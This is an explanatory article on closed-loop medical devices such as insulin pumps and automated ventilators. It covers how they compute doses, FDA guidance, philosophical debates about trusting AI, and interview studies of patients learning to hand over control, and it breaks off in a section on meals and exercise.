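# Trust in Medical Devices That Adapt to the Body: What Patients and Clinicians Need to Know Before Relying on One

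## How a device that adjusts treatment to the body works

A closed-loop medical device repeatedly measures a signal from the patient's body, calculates a treatment from it and delivers that treatment without waiting for a person. The most familiar example is an insulin pump that adjusts its dose using readings from a glucose sensor, which people with type 1 diabetes (whose bodies make little or no insulin) wear day and night. Hospitals use others, such as ventilators that change their own settings with each breath and infusion systems that keep blood pressure steady during an operation.

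*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to bedside machines of the 1960s and 1970s that infused insulin and sugar into a vein in response to glucose measurements. They worked but were far too bulky for daily life. Automated blood pressure control also began in the 1970s, according to *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026), and for a long time was used only in a few specialised units.

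Many of these devices keep patients alive, so if one stops or acts wrongly, death or serious harm can follow within seconds to days. Anyone who relies on such a device lets it make a decision that a nurse, a doctor or the patient used to make, and usually cannot check each dose before it is delivered. Whether that reliance is justified depends partly on people and institutions, but the first step is to understand how the device works, because it can compute every dose correctly and still do harm.

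### The loop and its parts

In September 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published design advice for closed-loop devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. Its diagram has four blocks: a sensor, a control algorithm, an actuator and the patient. The patient is included because the body's response to one dose affects the next measurement, which closes the loop.

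The sensor estimates the quantity that matters, often by measuring something related to it. A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood glucose from the fluid between the cells under the skin, which it reads every few minutes. For newborns on extra oxygen, doctors care about the oxygen saturation of arterial blood. It may not be possible to measure this continuously, so an automatic oxygen system has to rely on a pulse oximeter, a light sensor on the skin. The FDA notes that oximeters can be less accurate at low saturations, where an error would matter most.

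The control algorithm compares the measurement with a target and works out a dose. Blood-pressure control shows how simple the rule can be. Felippe and colleagues describe an early system that infused phenylephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels, at 100 micrograms a minute whenever systolic pressure fell below the patient's baseline, and stopped when pressure rose above it. This on–off rule kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of the target, but pressure swung back and forth around it. Later systems scaled the dose to the size of the error:

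infusion rate = (10 − error in %) × 3 mL per hour, never below 0 or above 60

The pump runs at 30 mL an hour when pressure is exactly on target. It runs at its maximum of 60 mL an hour when pressure is 10% below target, and stops when pressure is 10% above. The median error fell from 6.0% to between 4.4% and 5.4%, but these figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is loose.

Insulin systems mostly use more elaborate designs. A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller adds up the present error, the error accumulated so far and a term for how fast the reading is changing. A model predictive controller runs a mathematical model of the patient forward in time and picks the dose that should keep the forecast near the target. Forecasting helps because insulin acts slowly. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues summarise a randomised study in which each participant used both designs: glucose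 stayed in the target range 74.4% of the time under model predictive control and 63.7% under PID, with no significant difference in time spent too low. However, the forecasts depend on the model, so they become inaccurate when a patient's real sensitivity to insulin moves away from the modelled one. Fuzzy-logic controllers replace most of the equations with rules that imitate a clinician's reasoning.

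The actuator delivers the computed dose. It may be an infusion pump, a gas blender or an electrical stimulator, and it has limits, such as a maximum flow rate or a delay on start-up. An insulin pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

Engineers call anything other than the treatment that changes the measured quantity a disturbance. Meals are the classic example in diabetes. During surgery, a disturbance might be a second drug or a change in the patient's position. Users of many insulin systems enter meals by hand. If no one enters a disturbance, the algorithm can detect it only after it affects the sensor reading, which causes a delay.

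Delay is probably the hardest part of the problem. Rapid-acting insulin under the skin starts to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, and the glucose sensor adds its own lag. Blood-pressure drugs are much faster. Felippe and colleagues put the time from a change in pressure to an effect of treatment at two to four minutes when the device uses an arm cuff, and at 10 to 30 seconds with a catheter in an artery and a PID controller. They also say norepinephrine, the most common of these drugs, takes three to five minutes to act after a rate change, so the 10-to-30-second figure can hardly include the drug's full effect. With any delay, a controller that uses only the current reading will keep adding doses before the first one has worked. Insulin algorithms therefore subtract insulin still active from earlier doses when calculating a new one.

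### A worked dose

The following case is simplified and its figures are illustrative; nobody should dose from them. A glucose sensor reads 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and the target is 110. In this patient one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and 0.8 units from an earlier dose are still active. The device divides the gap by the effect of one unit and subtracts what is already on its way:

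(180 − 110) ÷ 50 − 0.8 = 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 units

The pump delivers 0.6 units, which brings the active insulin to 1.4 units. This lowers glucose by 1.4 × 50 = 70, from 180 to the target of 110.

Now suppose the true glucose is 140 mg/dL while the sensor still reads 180. The pump again delivers 0.6 units, bringing the active insulin to 1.4 units, which lowers the patient's glucose by 70, to 70 mg/dL. That is the usual threshold for low glucose and the bottom of the 70–180 target range used in *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Nefs, 2022). With a correct reading, the device would have calculated a need for (140 − 110) ÷ 50 = 0.6 units, found 0.8 already active and added none, and the patient would have settled at 100. The device made no calculation error, but it acts on the sensor's measurement, which was 40 mg/dL too high.

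The display would not reveal the error either. If the sensor keeps reading 40 too high, it will show 110 when the patient's true value is 70. An error of 40 at a true value of 140 is nearly 30%, which is large for a working sensor, but smaller errors cause harm in the same way, though less of it.

Real systems use similar arithmetic with more safeguards. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) describes the rules of Control-IQ, an algorithm that runs on a Tandem insulin pump and reached the US market in January 2020. The algorithm predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction is above 180, it calculates a correction dose aimed at 110 and delivers only 60% of it, at most once an hour. If the prediction is below 112.5, it reduces the background (basal) flow of insulin, and below 70 it stops that flow.

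In the worked case, the 60% rule would cut the dose from 0.6 to 0.36 units and leave the patient at 82 instead of 70. The protection against lows would help less because it depends on the same sensor. If readings are 40 too high, a predicted 112.5 means a true 72.5, and a predicted 70 means a true 30. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* points out that Control-IQ cannot take back a correction it has already delivered.

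### The main families, and how soon a stop does harm

Among devices that adjust treatment to the body, automated insulin delivery systems have the most users outside hospital. Most current systems are hybrid, so the user must still announce meals. How quickly a failure causes harm depends on which part fails. When Control-IQ loses its sensor signal for 20 minutes, the automation ends and the pump returns to its preset rates, which amounts to ordinary pump treatment. A blocked or dislodged tube is much more serious. Pumps carry only rapid-acting insulin, so the patient has no long-acting background dose, and acids called ketones can build up and cause ketoacidosis, which is life-threatening. *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* puts the limit for disconnecting a pump at one hour, after which ketones may start to rise. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents*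 gives four to six hours for ketones to develop. The one-hour limit is better read as a safety margin and the four to six hours as a rough timeline; either way, the patient has hours. Because of this risk, British hospital guidelines, in *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, advise pump users to keep insulin pens in reserve.

A closed-loop ventilator leaves far less time to respond to a failure, because a patient who cannot breathe unaided begins to suffer brain injury within minutes if ventilation stops altogether. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, monitors the patient's breathing effort, airway pressures, blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. According to *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation*, clinicians choose target ranges for the two gases, and the ventilator then sets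 the size and rate of the breaths, the oxygen content and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Clinicians can also limit the range of these settings. For example, the trial protocol *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II* restricts the pressure between breaths to 5 to 12 cm of water and the oxygen content to 30% to 100%.

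Closed-loop anaesthesia systems adjust the dose of an inhaled anaesthetic based on its concentration in the patient's exhaled breath, or the dose of an infused one based on electrical activity recorded from the scalp. If the drug stops flowing, the patient can begin to wake within minutes, possibly during surgery. Too much can depress breathing and blood pressure.

Blood-pressure systems adjust vasopressors, drugs that raise pressure, and minutes matter here too. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) note in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* that even brief episodes of low pressure are associated with kidney injury, heart injury and higher mortality. Low pressure may not cause all of this harm, because sicker patients also have more of it. Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians typically take more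 than two minutes to respond once pressure has dropped, which is much of the argument for automating the job.

The remaining two families of devices are implanted. Adaptive deep brain stimulation, used mainly in Parkinson's disease, adjusts the strength of an electrical current in response to a brain signal that the implant records. If it stops, tremor and stiffness usually return within minutes to hours, and in rare cases patients who have depended on stimulation for years deteriorate dangerously over days. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock when it detects a lethal one. If it stops working, the patient comes to no harm unless such a rhythm occurs, in which case they can die within minutes.

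### Three kinds of adaptation, and the place of machine learning

When people say these devices "adapt", they can mean response, personalisation or updates. In response, the dose changes as the reading changes, under rules that stay fixed. Personalisation tunes the rules to one patient. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a Control-IQ user can change the basal rates, the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate and the correction factor (the 50 mg/dL per unit in the worked case), but not the glucose target or the five hours for which the algorithm counts insulin as active. *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology* reports that more aggressive settings were associated with more time in range and slightly more low glucose in user data. Some devices do part of the tuning themselves, and Nefs describes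 a learning process during which the user has to refrain from micromanaging. An update replaces the rules with new software, on a device the patient may have used for years. Both personalisation and updates raise the question of how far past experience with the device still predicts its behaviour.

None of the three requires machine learning, in which software derives its rules from training data. Commercial hybrid insulin systems use model predictive control, PID or fuzzy logic, according to *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*. Companies keep the details of their algorithms proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect them fully. Blood-pressure controllers use similar methods. The meta-analysis by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pools six randomised trials with 215 patients, all of which used fuzzy-logic, PID-based or rule-based controllers.

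Learned insulin controllers have been tested in small trials. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report a pilot study in which a neural network kept participants' glucose in range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for an established model predictive controller, with a sixth of the computation. On those figures, the neural network needs less computation but controls glucose about equally well. Another group trained a neural network to detect meals that the user had not announced. It detected 83.3% of them, after an average of 25.9 minutes, which is a long delay given how slowly insulin acts. In a trial that 13 adults completed, the system reduced time spent with high glucose by 10.8% compared with a hybrid controller. A third neural-network controller has been tested in a trial of six adults. Evidence about living with closed-loop devices therefore comes overwhelmingly from conventional algorithms,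 and it may not apply to learned ones.

### What the FDA guidance of 2023 covers

FDA issued draft guidance on these devices in December 2021 and the final version on 29 September 2023, eight years after a public workshop on their use in critical care. The agency calls them "physiologic closed-loop controlled devices" and gives five examples: anaesthesia machines, ventilators and other oxygen devices, systems that stabilise blood pressure with fluids or drugs, automated insulin delivery, and systems that control body temperature. The guidance covers what manufacturers should submit to the agency before sale about a device's design, risks, labelling, and testing on the bench, in simulation, in animals and with users. FDA makes no specific recommendations on clinical studies because the devices differ too much.

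FDA says parts of the guidance may apply to implanted neurostimulators and pacemakers, but that these devices may raise further issues outside its scope, such as the effects of long-term use. The guidance therefore only partly covers adaptive brain stimulators, and presumably the same is true of implanted defibrillators, which FDA does not mention by name.

The guidance is not binding on manufacturers or FDA. The word "should" in it indicates a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Binding requirements are in statutes and regulations, including the quality system rules for manufacturers, a revised version of which took effect on 2 February 2026.

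FDA says the guidance is not meant to provide specific recommendations on machine learning, and it encourages companies to discuss the design and testing of learned algorithms with the agency directly. One paragraph lists what a submission for such an algorithm should describe: the model's architecture, how the company trained it, how it divided the data between training and testing, and how closely the patients in those data resemble the people who will use the device. The guidance requests this information but sets no standard that a learned controller must meet, and it gives no advice on controllers that keep learning after sale.

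## What it means to trust a device, and when trust is justified

People often say that patients trust the closed-loop devices they depend on. "Trust" can refer to what a patient does, what the patient believes about the device, or sometimes what the device is really like, and these do not always match.

A patient can rely completely on a device without trusting it. A hypothetical patient, for example, cannot breathe unaided and lives at home on a closed-loop ventilator. He has read about recalls, thinks the manufacturer hides faults, and would switch to another machine tomorrow if he could. He still leaves the ventilator to breathe for him every night while he sleeps, because he cannot live without it. He does not trust it, if trust is the attitude that the device will serve his interests in a situation where he will be harmed if it does not. The ventilator may be trustworthy whatever he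 thinks of it, because that depends on the properties of the machine, its maker and its supervision.

Real users experience milder versions of this. In *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes*, a 16-year-old describes pricking her finger to check an insulin system she was already using but did not yet trust.

*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) splits trust into two parts. Someone has simple trust in a system if they are willing to rely on it without planning to gather more information about whether it works. They have reflective trust if they believe it is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that give them good reason to rely on it unchecked. Full trust needs both. A nurse who thinks highly of a ventilator but still checks it every hour has only reflective trust. Ferrario and colleagues call that combination "deviant",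 but it is good practice on a hospital ward. The man at home has neither kind of trust while he keeps watching the display.

Suppose he stops watching because he could do nothing about a fault anyway. He now relies on the machine without gathering information, which looks like simple trust but is closer to resignation, so the definition depends heavily on the word "willing" to tell the two apart. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* has more trouble with this case, because it treats trust as a measure of how efficiently a person relies on a system and concludes that all reliance involves trust. This works for a hospital deciding how much monitoring to pay for, but it seems to imply that the man at home trusts his ventilator more once he gives up watching it.

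### What people base their trust on

Most research on trust in machines borrows from a theory about people at work. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. The trusting person expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control what happens; *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* gives the full wording. The model names three qualities that make a person seem worth trusting:

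- ability, which means skill at the task
- benevolence, which means motives that line up with the trusting person's own
- integrity, which means holding to principles that the trusting person accepts

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* explains that the model also distinguishes trust from its causes and from the risks people take because of it. Where there is no risk, the model uses the term "confidence" instead of "trust". By the model's definition of trust, the man on the ventilator does not trust the machine, because he is vulnerable without being willing in any ordinary sense.

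Lee and See adapted the model to automation in 2004. They replaced ability with performance, or how well the system does its job; integrity with process, which covers how the algorithm works and whether its behaviour is understandable and predictable; and benevolence with purpose, or why the designers built it. According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, they had the more established mechanical automation of the time in mind, so their version fits conventional controllers fairly well.

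For Control-IQ, the insulin algorithm described earlier, performance would include the share of time a user's glucose stays in range, and process would include the algorithm's rules for limiting correction doses. Purpose is what its developers meant it to achieve.

The bases of trust in people do not all apply equally well to machines. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that machines plainly have abilities, but that people may not see them as having integrity or benevolence. The three bases also differ in how much a patient can find out. A patient can learn a good deal about performance from a few weeks of glucose readings. Process is only partly visible because the algorithms are proprietary. Purpose does not show directly in the device's behaviour because it is a fact about the people who designed it, so judging an insulin pump on all three bases also means judging the company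 behind it.

### When overriding the device pays

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people get reliance on automation wrong. *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* summarises them as misuse, which is relying on automation for more than it can do, and disuse, which is refusing to use it and getting a worse outcome. Users avoid both if their trust is calibrated, meaning it rises and falls with how well the device performs in each situation.

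An invented count shows how easily a careful user can slip into disuse. Suppose someone with an insulin system meets 100 doubtful moments, when the device's decision looks odd. The device is right in 90 of them and wrong in 10. The user overrides it 30 times. Six of those overrides replace a wrong decision and 24 replace a right one. Assume, to keep it simple, that overriding a wrong decision fixes it and overriding a right one creates an error. Then

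errors = 10 − 6 + 24 = 28

If the user had never intervened, there would have been 10 errors. The user's 30 overrides caught six device errors, while 30 picked at random would catch three on average. But the device's right decisions outnumber its wrong ones nine to one, so even someone fairly good at spotting errors will mostly overturn right decisions.

Overriding the device when it is wrong removes an error, and overriding it when it is right adds one, so overrides reduce the total only if more than half of them are justified. If the device makes 10 errors, a user who overrides it 20 times or more cannot reduce the total, even by catching all 10. The table shows results for other numbers.

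| Case | Device right, out of 100 | Overrides | Justified | Needless | Errors if the user never overrides | Errors with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent overriding | 90 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 10 | 28 |
| Selective overriding | 90 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Frequent overriding, weaker device | 60 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 40 | 32 |

With the weaker device, the user's judgement is exactly as good as in the case of frequent overriding. They still catch 6 in 10 wrong decisions and overturn 24 in 90 right ones, but overriding now helps because the device is wrong more often. For this user, overriding changes from harmful to helpful when the device is right less than about 69 times in 100.

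A single level of trust in a device makes little sense, because the same pump may do very well overnight and much less well during a run the user hasn't entered. Nefs notes that even experienced users have least confidence in insulin systems around meals and exercise. They are right to be less confident then if those are the situations where the systems perform worst.

The count also ignores that some errors do more harm than others. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) makes this point about tools built on language models, but it holds for any device that doses. Suppose each device error would have caused a dangerous low, while each needless override only leaves glucose somewhat high for an hour. If a low is more than four times as bad as that hour of high glucose, preventing six lows outweighs 24 needless overrides, and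 the frequent overrider was right to intervene. But needless overrides can also do more harm than the errors they catch, if the user overrides by adding insulin and causes a low.

In practice, the user does not know which of the device's decisions are wrong. If the sensor reads too high, the user and the algorithm both rely on the same false number. A finger-prick test gives the user information that the device does not have. Overriding the device on a hunch is much riskier than testing first. In *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*, some users of an open-source insulin system said they had overridden it whenever they had doubts, and in hindsight thought this was counterproductive.

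### Trusting for good reasons

A person can also trust a trustworthy device for a bad reason. Starke and Ienca (2022), in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, classify cases by whether a medical AI system is trustworthy, whether the person trusts or distrusts it, and whether their reason is a good one. Of the eight possible combinations, the only appropriate ones are trusting a trustworthy system and distrusting an untrustworthy one, each for a good reason. Distrust here means judging the system to be untrustworthy, which is more than lacking trust.

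Starke and Ienca describe a patient who trusts a sound system only because it is convenient. Nothing goes wrong this time, but they object that the same habit would lead the patient to trust a dangerous system that was equally convenient. In another of their cases, someone trusts an unsound system because one of its recommendations happened to match medical guidelines. An insulin user who trusts a pump to handle a marathon after three good nights is making a similar mistake, even if the pump is good, because the evidence comes from a different situation.

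Starke and Ienca distinguish internal grounds for trust, where a person can follow how the system reaches its output, from external ones, where testing shows how it behaves in a given setting. They also cite Durán and Jongsma, who defend trust in AI whose workings nobody can follow if it meets four conditions: its developers have verified and validated it, it stays reliable when conditions vary, it has a record of success, and it fits expert knowledge. Few patients could check any of this. Starke and Ienca allow them to rely on a regulator's approval, which is reasonable only as far as the regulator examined what the patient is worried about.

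Ferrario and colleagues add a reason to trust that does not depend on evidence. Checking takes effort, and people may be better off without it. A parent who gets up three times a night to check a child's glucose needs sleep, and so has a strong reason to stop. That is a reason to want a trustworthy pump, and perhaps to accept some risk with the current one, but it does not make the pump safer. An exhausted parent can easily mistake a reason to stop checking for evidence that the pump is safe.

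### The argument that people can rely on AI but not trust it

So far this section has assumed that a device is the sort of thing a person can trust. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), denies this for AI systems. His argument runs as follows:

1. Relying on someone is different from trusting them. A thief has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do it again, but he does not trust her to. A man in chronic pain does trust the GP who has supported him for 15 years.
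2. What makes the difference is the other person's motives or duties. The philosopher Annette Baier held that to trust people is to rely on their good will, and not just on their dependable habits. For Russell Hardin, you must believe that they take your interests into account because they are yours. Others hold that you rely on people when you predict what they will do, and trust them when you judge that they ought to do it.
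3. An AI system has no good will and no other motives. It cannot have duties either, because nobody could sensibly blame it for failing in them. If it gets a diagnosis wrong and the patient dies, people look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.
4. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, any more than they can trust the sun to rise. To call it trustworthy is only to say that it is reliable.
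5. If AI comes to outperform doctors, doctors will have to defer to it. Patients will then depend on something they cannot trust, where they used to trust a person.

Hatherley was writing mainly about deep learning for diagnosis, but the first four steps do not depend on learning. They apply equally to a conventional controller, which also has no good will.

The fifth step fits some closed-loop devices better than others. Hatherley accepts that little would change if AI were another tool like a thermometer, because the patient would still be trusting the doctor who interprets the reading. With a closed-loop device, no doctor interprets each measurement before the device gives a dose. In anaesthesia or intensive care, the device takes over decisions that a clinician used to make. An insulin pump mostly replaces the patient's own arithmetic, so there was less trust between people to lose.

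Ferrario and colleagues' earlier definition conflicts with step 2. It defines trust as relying on something without checking it, and trustworthiness as having properties that justify doing so, with no mention of motives. This covers both pumps and people. It also seems to cover the thief, who has good evidence about the homeowner's habits and has stopped watching her. Ferrario and colleagues could accept that he trusts her in a thin sense, but anyone convinced by Hatherley's example will feel that something is missing from the definition.

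*Trust in Medical AI*, a discussion of diabetes apps, gives a softer answer by distinguishing two kinds of trust, one between people and one between people and AI. Both have reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability to risk at their core, but only trust between people requires human characteristics.

Starke, Brule and colleagues, in *Intentional machines* (2022), challenge step 3 instead. They argue that AI systems do have intentions, which are "technically mediated" and come from their developers. They propose judging a system on its reliability, its competence and these intentions. The last of these is close to what Lee and See called purpose, and it usefully directs attention to what the maker was trying to do. But it probably doesn't answer Baier, because an anonymous designer's wish to help patients in general is very different from a GP's good will towards the person in front of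 her.

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, mostly thinks Hatherley's argument does not matter. He cites Mark Coeckelbergh's account, in which artificial agents can be trustworthy. He adds that even if Hatherley is right, patients mainly want accurate and consistent output, and it is odd to fault a machine for lacking motives that nobody should have expected it to have.

Mainz seems right about the next dose, because accuracy serves an insulin user better than good will. It is less clear that this holds over the next five years. A pump stays reliable only if people investigate complaints, fix faults and warn users promptly, and whether they do depends on their motives and duties. The good will of the people behind a closed-loop device therefore matters to someone living with one.

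### Who answers to the patient

Neither side of the dispute thinks the device itself can be held responsible for what it does. Hatherley says blame falls on designers, clinicians and hospitals. Ferrario and colleagues think current AI cannot have moral obligations, but they leave room for its developers to have obligations towards the people who trust it.

The earlier dosing example, in which a false sensor reading led the pump to give too much insulin, shows why each party's responsibilities need to be spelled out. The sensor's maker might have to answer for the reading, the pump's maker for how the algorithm handles doubtful readings, and the clinic for the settings and training. A patient told only that "the system" failed doesn't know whom to question. Starke and Ienca report a related worry among critics that companies can use talk of trustworthy AI for ethics washing, or looking ethical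 without changing what they do.

Hatherley holds that a patient's trust in a clinician creates a duty. Mainz objects with a story about a Jehovah's Witness who needs a transfusion from his daughter to survive surgery. He refuses it, trusts his doctor not to tell his wife about the option, and dies. Mainz finds it implausible that this trust alone morally obliged the doctor to keep silent, and concludes that duties come from the facts of a situation, not from anyone's attitude. The story is contentious because many people would say that a doctor owes a patient confidentiality. But if duties do come from the facts, the man on the ventilator, who trusts nobody, has the same claim to warnings and repairs as a trusting patient.

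Patients also trust several parties at once. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe a chain of trust for medical AI built on opaque machine learning models, in which patients trust their doctors to interpret the tool's output responsibly, doctors trust the tool, and institutions trust that it will fit their standards. The chain is different for a closed-loop device, because the doctor chooses the device and its settings but does not review each dose before the patient receives it. The patient trusts the device directly, and trusts the doctor to have chosen it sensibly. The doctor cannot inspect the algorithm either, and so depends on the maker's data and the regulator who reviewed them.

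Mattioli and Pelillo draw on Holland and Stocks's distinction between relying on a doctor's ordinary competence and trusting the doctor to consider one's individual needs when the right treatment is uncertain. A device can hardly offer that consideration. An insulin pump can work well and have personal settings, but it will not detect that its user fears low blood sugar because of a bad episode last month. Users appear to distinguish these kinds of trust. In *Toward Diabetes Device Development*, almost all the young people and parents said trust in the health care team mattered to them, while several trusted their own bodies and the blood glucose meter more than the sensor.

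Patients can also extend their trust in clinicians to a device without any new evidence about the device. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* found that patients' trust in a diagnostic AI tool grew out of earlier good experiences with health professionals. One man mentioned his hernia operation, his knee and his shoulder. A successful knee replacement is no evidence that software reads prostate samples correctly, but it is some evidence that the hospital employs careful people. That helps if those people checked the software before using it and have a say in how it is used now. A patient with a closed-loop device could reasonably ask the clinician whether either is true of that device.

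### Measuring trust, and why the measures disagree

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes self-report as the main way to find out how trustworthy people think a system is. Körber's questionnaire follows Lee and See's three bases, with items on the system's competence and reliability, its understandability and predictability, and its developers' intentions. Interviews reveal more about people's reasons but usually include fewer people, and a study that interviews only current users will miss those who gave up on the device. Researchers can also measure behavior, such as how often people override the device, switch it off or check its readings.

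The man on the ventilator would score close to zero on a trust questionnaire, but a log of his behaviour would show him using the device every hour of every day. Both results are correct, because the questionnaire measures his beliefs and the log measures his reliance. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes how researchers treat trust as a willingness, a belief, a feeling or a behaviour, and cites a review that collected more than 300 definitions. Two studies of trust may therefore measure different things.

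Override counts are also an imperfect measure of trust. A user who trusts the pump may still override it because they have information it lacks, such as a plan to go swimming. Others may distrust it but never intervene, for fear of making things worse. A user who wants a larger dose can enter carbohydrates they do not intend to eat, which the log records as a meal, not an override. Logs do not record worry either. A parent in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* said of a closed-loop system, "it's delivering deadly insulin into my son, 24/7".

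New users often watch the system closely for some weeks and then relax, so a questionnaire from the first week and a log from the sixth month could differ even if both are accurate. A single overall score also averages quiet nights with difficult afternoons, so it cannot show whether trust varies between them.

To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers need to know how often the device was right as well as how often the user overrode it. In the invented count, 30 overrides in 100 doubtful moments raised errors from 10 to 28. If the device had been wrong 40 times and every override had caught an error, the same 30 overrides would have cut errors from 40 to 10. To distinguish these cases, researchers need an independent measurement, such as a blood test, and a judgement about what would have happened if the user had left the device alone. They can estimate that with a simulation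 but cannot observe it, because an overridden device never delivers the dose it had chosen.

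## How patients learn to hand over control

The fullest accounts of how patients come to trust a closed-loop device come from interviews with people who use automated insulin delivery. They live with the device day and night and can choose many times a day whether to step in. The systems in these interviews run conventional control algorithms. When users say a system "learns", they mean it adjusts its dosing based on their insulin needs over recent days.

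### The probation period

For *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, researchers in the UK interviewed 24 people (ten adults, five adolescents and nine parents) before they or their child started on a hybrid system, and again three months later. At the first interview, they expected the system to even out highs and lows but had mixed feelings about giving up control. They planned to check glucose often and to disconnect or override the system whenever they had doubts, and one parent did not intend to let their son out of sight.

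The participants did much as they had planned. For several weeks they kept checking the system's graphs, and one adult did so about every five minutes in the first week. They relaxed after watching the system make dosing decisions that seemed sensible to them and respond to high and low glucose faster than they could. By the second interview they were pricking their fingers less often and giving fewer correction doses.

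Other users went through the same sequence at very different speeds. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 11 adults who had spent eight weeks on a system that needed no meal announcements. Several had been very worried about handing over control. All 11 said they trusted the system by the end, most of them after a few days to a couple of weeks, though one man carried his old pump as a backup for the first two weeks. *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes* covers five adults and five children in a trial of an open-source system. One adult described anxiously watching the phone for only 24 to 48 hours.

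Handing over control can take months. For *What training and support do people need*, Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025) spoke to 22 adults in Scotland who had used Control-IQ for between six months and a year. One participant fought the system for a couple of months because it kept doing things the participant had not chosen to do.

The slow start may be partly because the device wasn't working well yet. These users began with the settings from their old pumps, and staff had to change the basal rates, correction factors or carbohydrate ratios several times for most of them. One user's control got worse at first, which the user took for a normal early problem until staff explained that all the settings were wrong. Users were right to have little trust in the device during those weeks. Several were grateful to nurses who encouraged them to trust the system, but that is good advice only once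 someone has checked the settings.

Partners also need time to trust a device. Hagan, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Systems*, interviewed 14 users and 12 partners from a pilot in the English health service. Some users doubted the technology from the start, and failed sensors or blocked tubing confirmed their doubts. Trust came when graphs and results showed improvement. One partner said the couple kept thinking they needed to intervene, then left the system alone and were amazed at how quickly it brought the user's glucose back under control.

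In *Trust in hybrid closed loop among people with diabetes*, Tanenbaum, Iturralde and colleagues (2017) interviewed 32 people after a trial and identified features of the situation, the system and the person that influenced their trust. Participants tried to override the system when they did not trust it, and had less work and stress when they trusted it. In *A qualitative study exploring the perspectives of people*, by Quintal, Messier and colleagues (2020), people who were only considering a hybrid system said they might trust it at once or gradually, but that this could depend on how it performed.

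### How good a test it is

Watching the graphs is a reasonable way to check the algorithm, because users can see whether the dose goes up and down when it should. But they can easily miss sensor errors this way, because the graph and the dose depend on the same readings.

Finger-prick tests and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, are both independent checks. A 31-year-old woman in the English pilot said that her falling HbA1c gave her the confidence to trust the system properly. A falling HbA1c is better evidence than a good-looking graph, but HbA1c responds slowly, and an average can hide dangerous lows.

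A few weeks are also too short to reveal rare faults. Suppose, for illustration, that something goes wrong on one night in 100, and that each night is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no fault at all in three weeks is

0.99²¹ ≈ 0.81

About four in five users would finish a three-week probation without encountering the problem. They would have good reason to trust the pump on an ordinary night, but they wouldn't know what happens when the problem occurs.

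Users may also take back control when their routine changes. In the UK study with two rounds of interviews, the algorithm worked from the previous three days of data, and one parent found it slow to readjust when the school holidays began. The boy's glucose kept going low, and the parent didn't understand why and interfered. Parents and people with irregular routines said they gained confidence only once they understood how the system learned. After that, a bad first day of the holidays no longer looked like a malfunction. *Interviews with Indigenous Māori* recommends that clinics teach users how the algorithm makes decisions, including the behaviour most likely to raise doubts, such as counting carbohydrate eaten to treat a low when it recommends later doses.

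Some users end up trusting the device too much. *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes* reports interviews with five South Africans aged 15 to 18, all of whom struggled to trust their system at first. A 16-year-old used to prick her finger to check it, but later decided that it had proved itself "perfect" time and time again. A 17-year-old said that technology is not perfect, and he gave himself a manual dose when the system failed to bring his glucose down enough. Both were meeting their glucose targets, but his trust seems better calibrated.

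### Meals and exercise

Trust comes more easily at night, when insulin needs are steadier. All 11 users of the fully closed loop were happy with their overnight glucose, but their experiences after meals varied. One man said the insulin worked too slowly and his glucose was high more often than not. Another still had spikes, particularly after breakfast.

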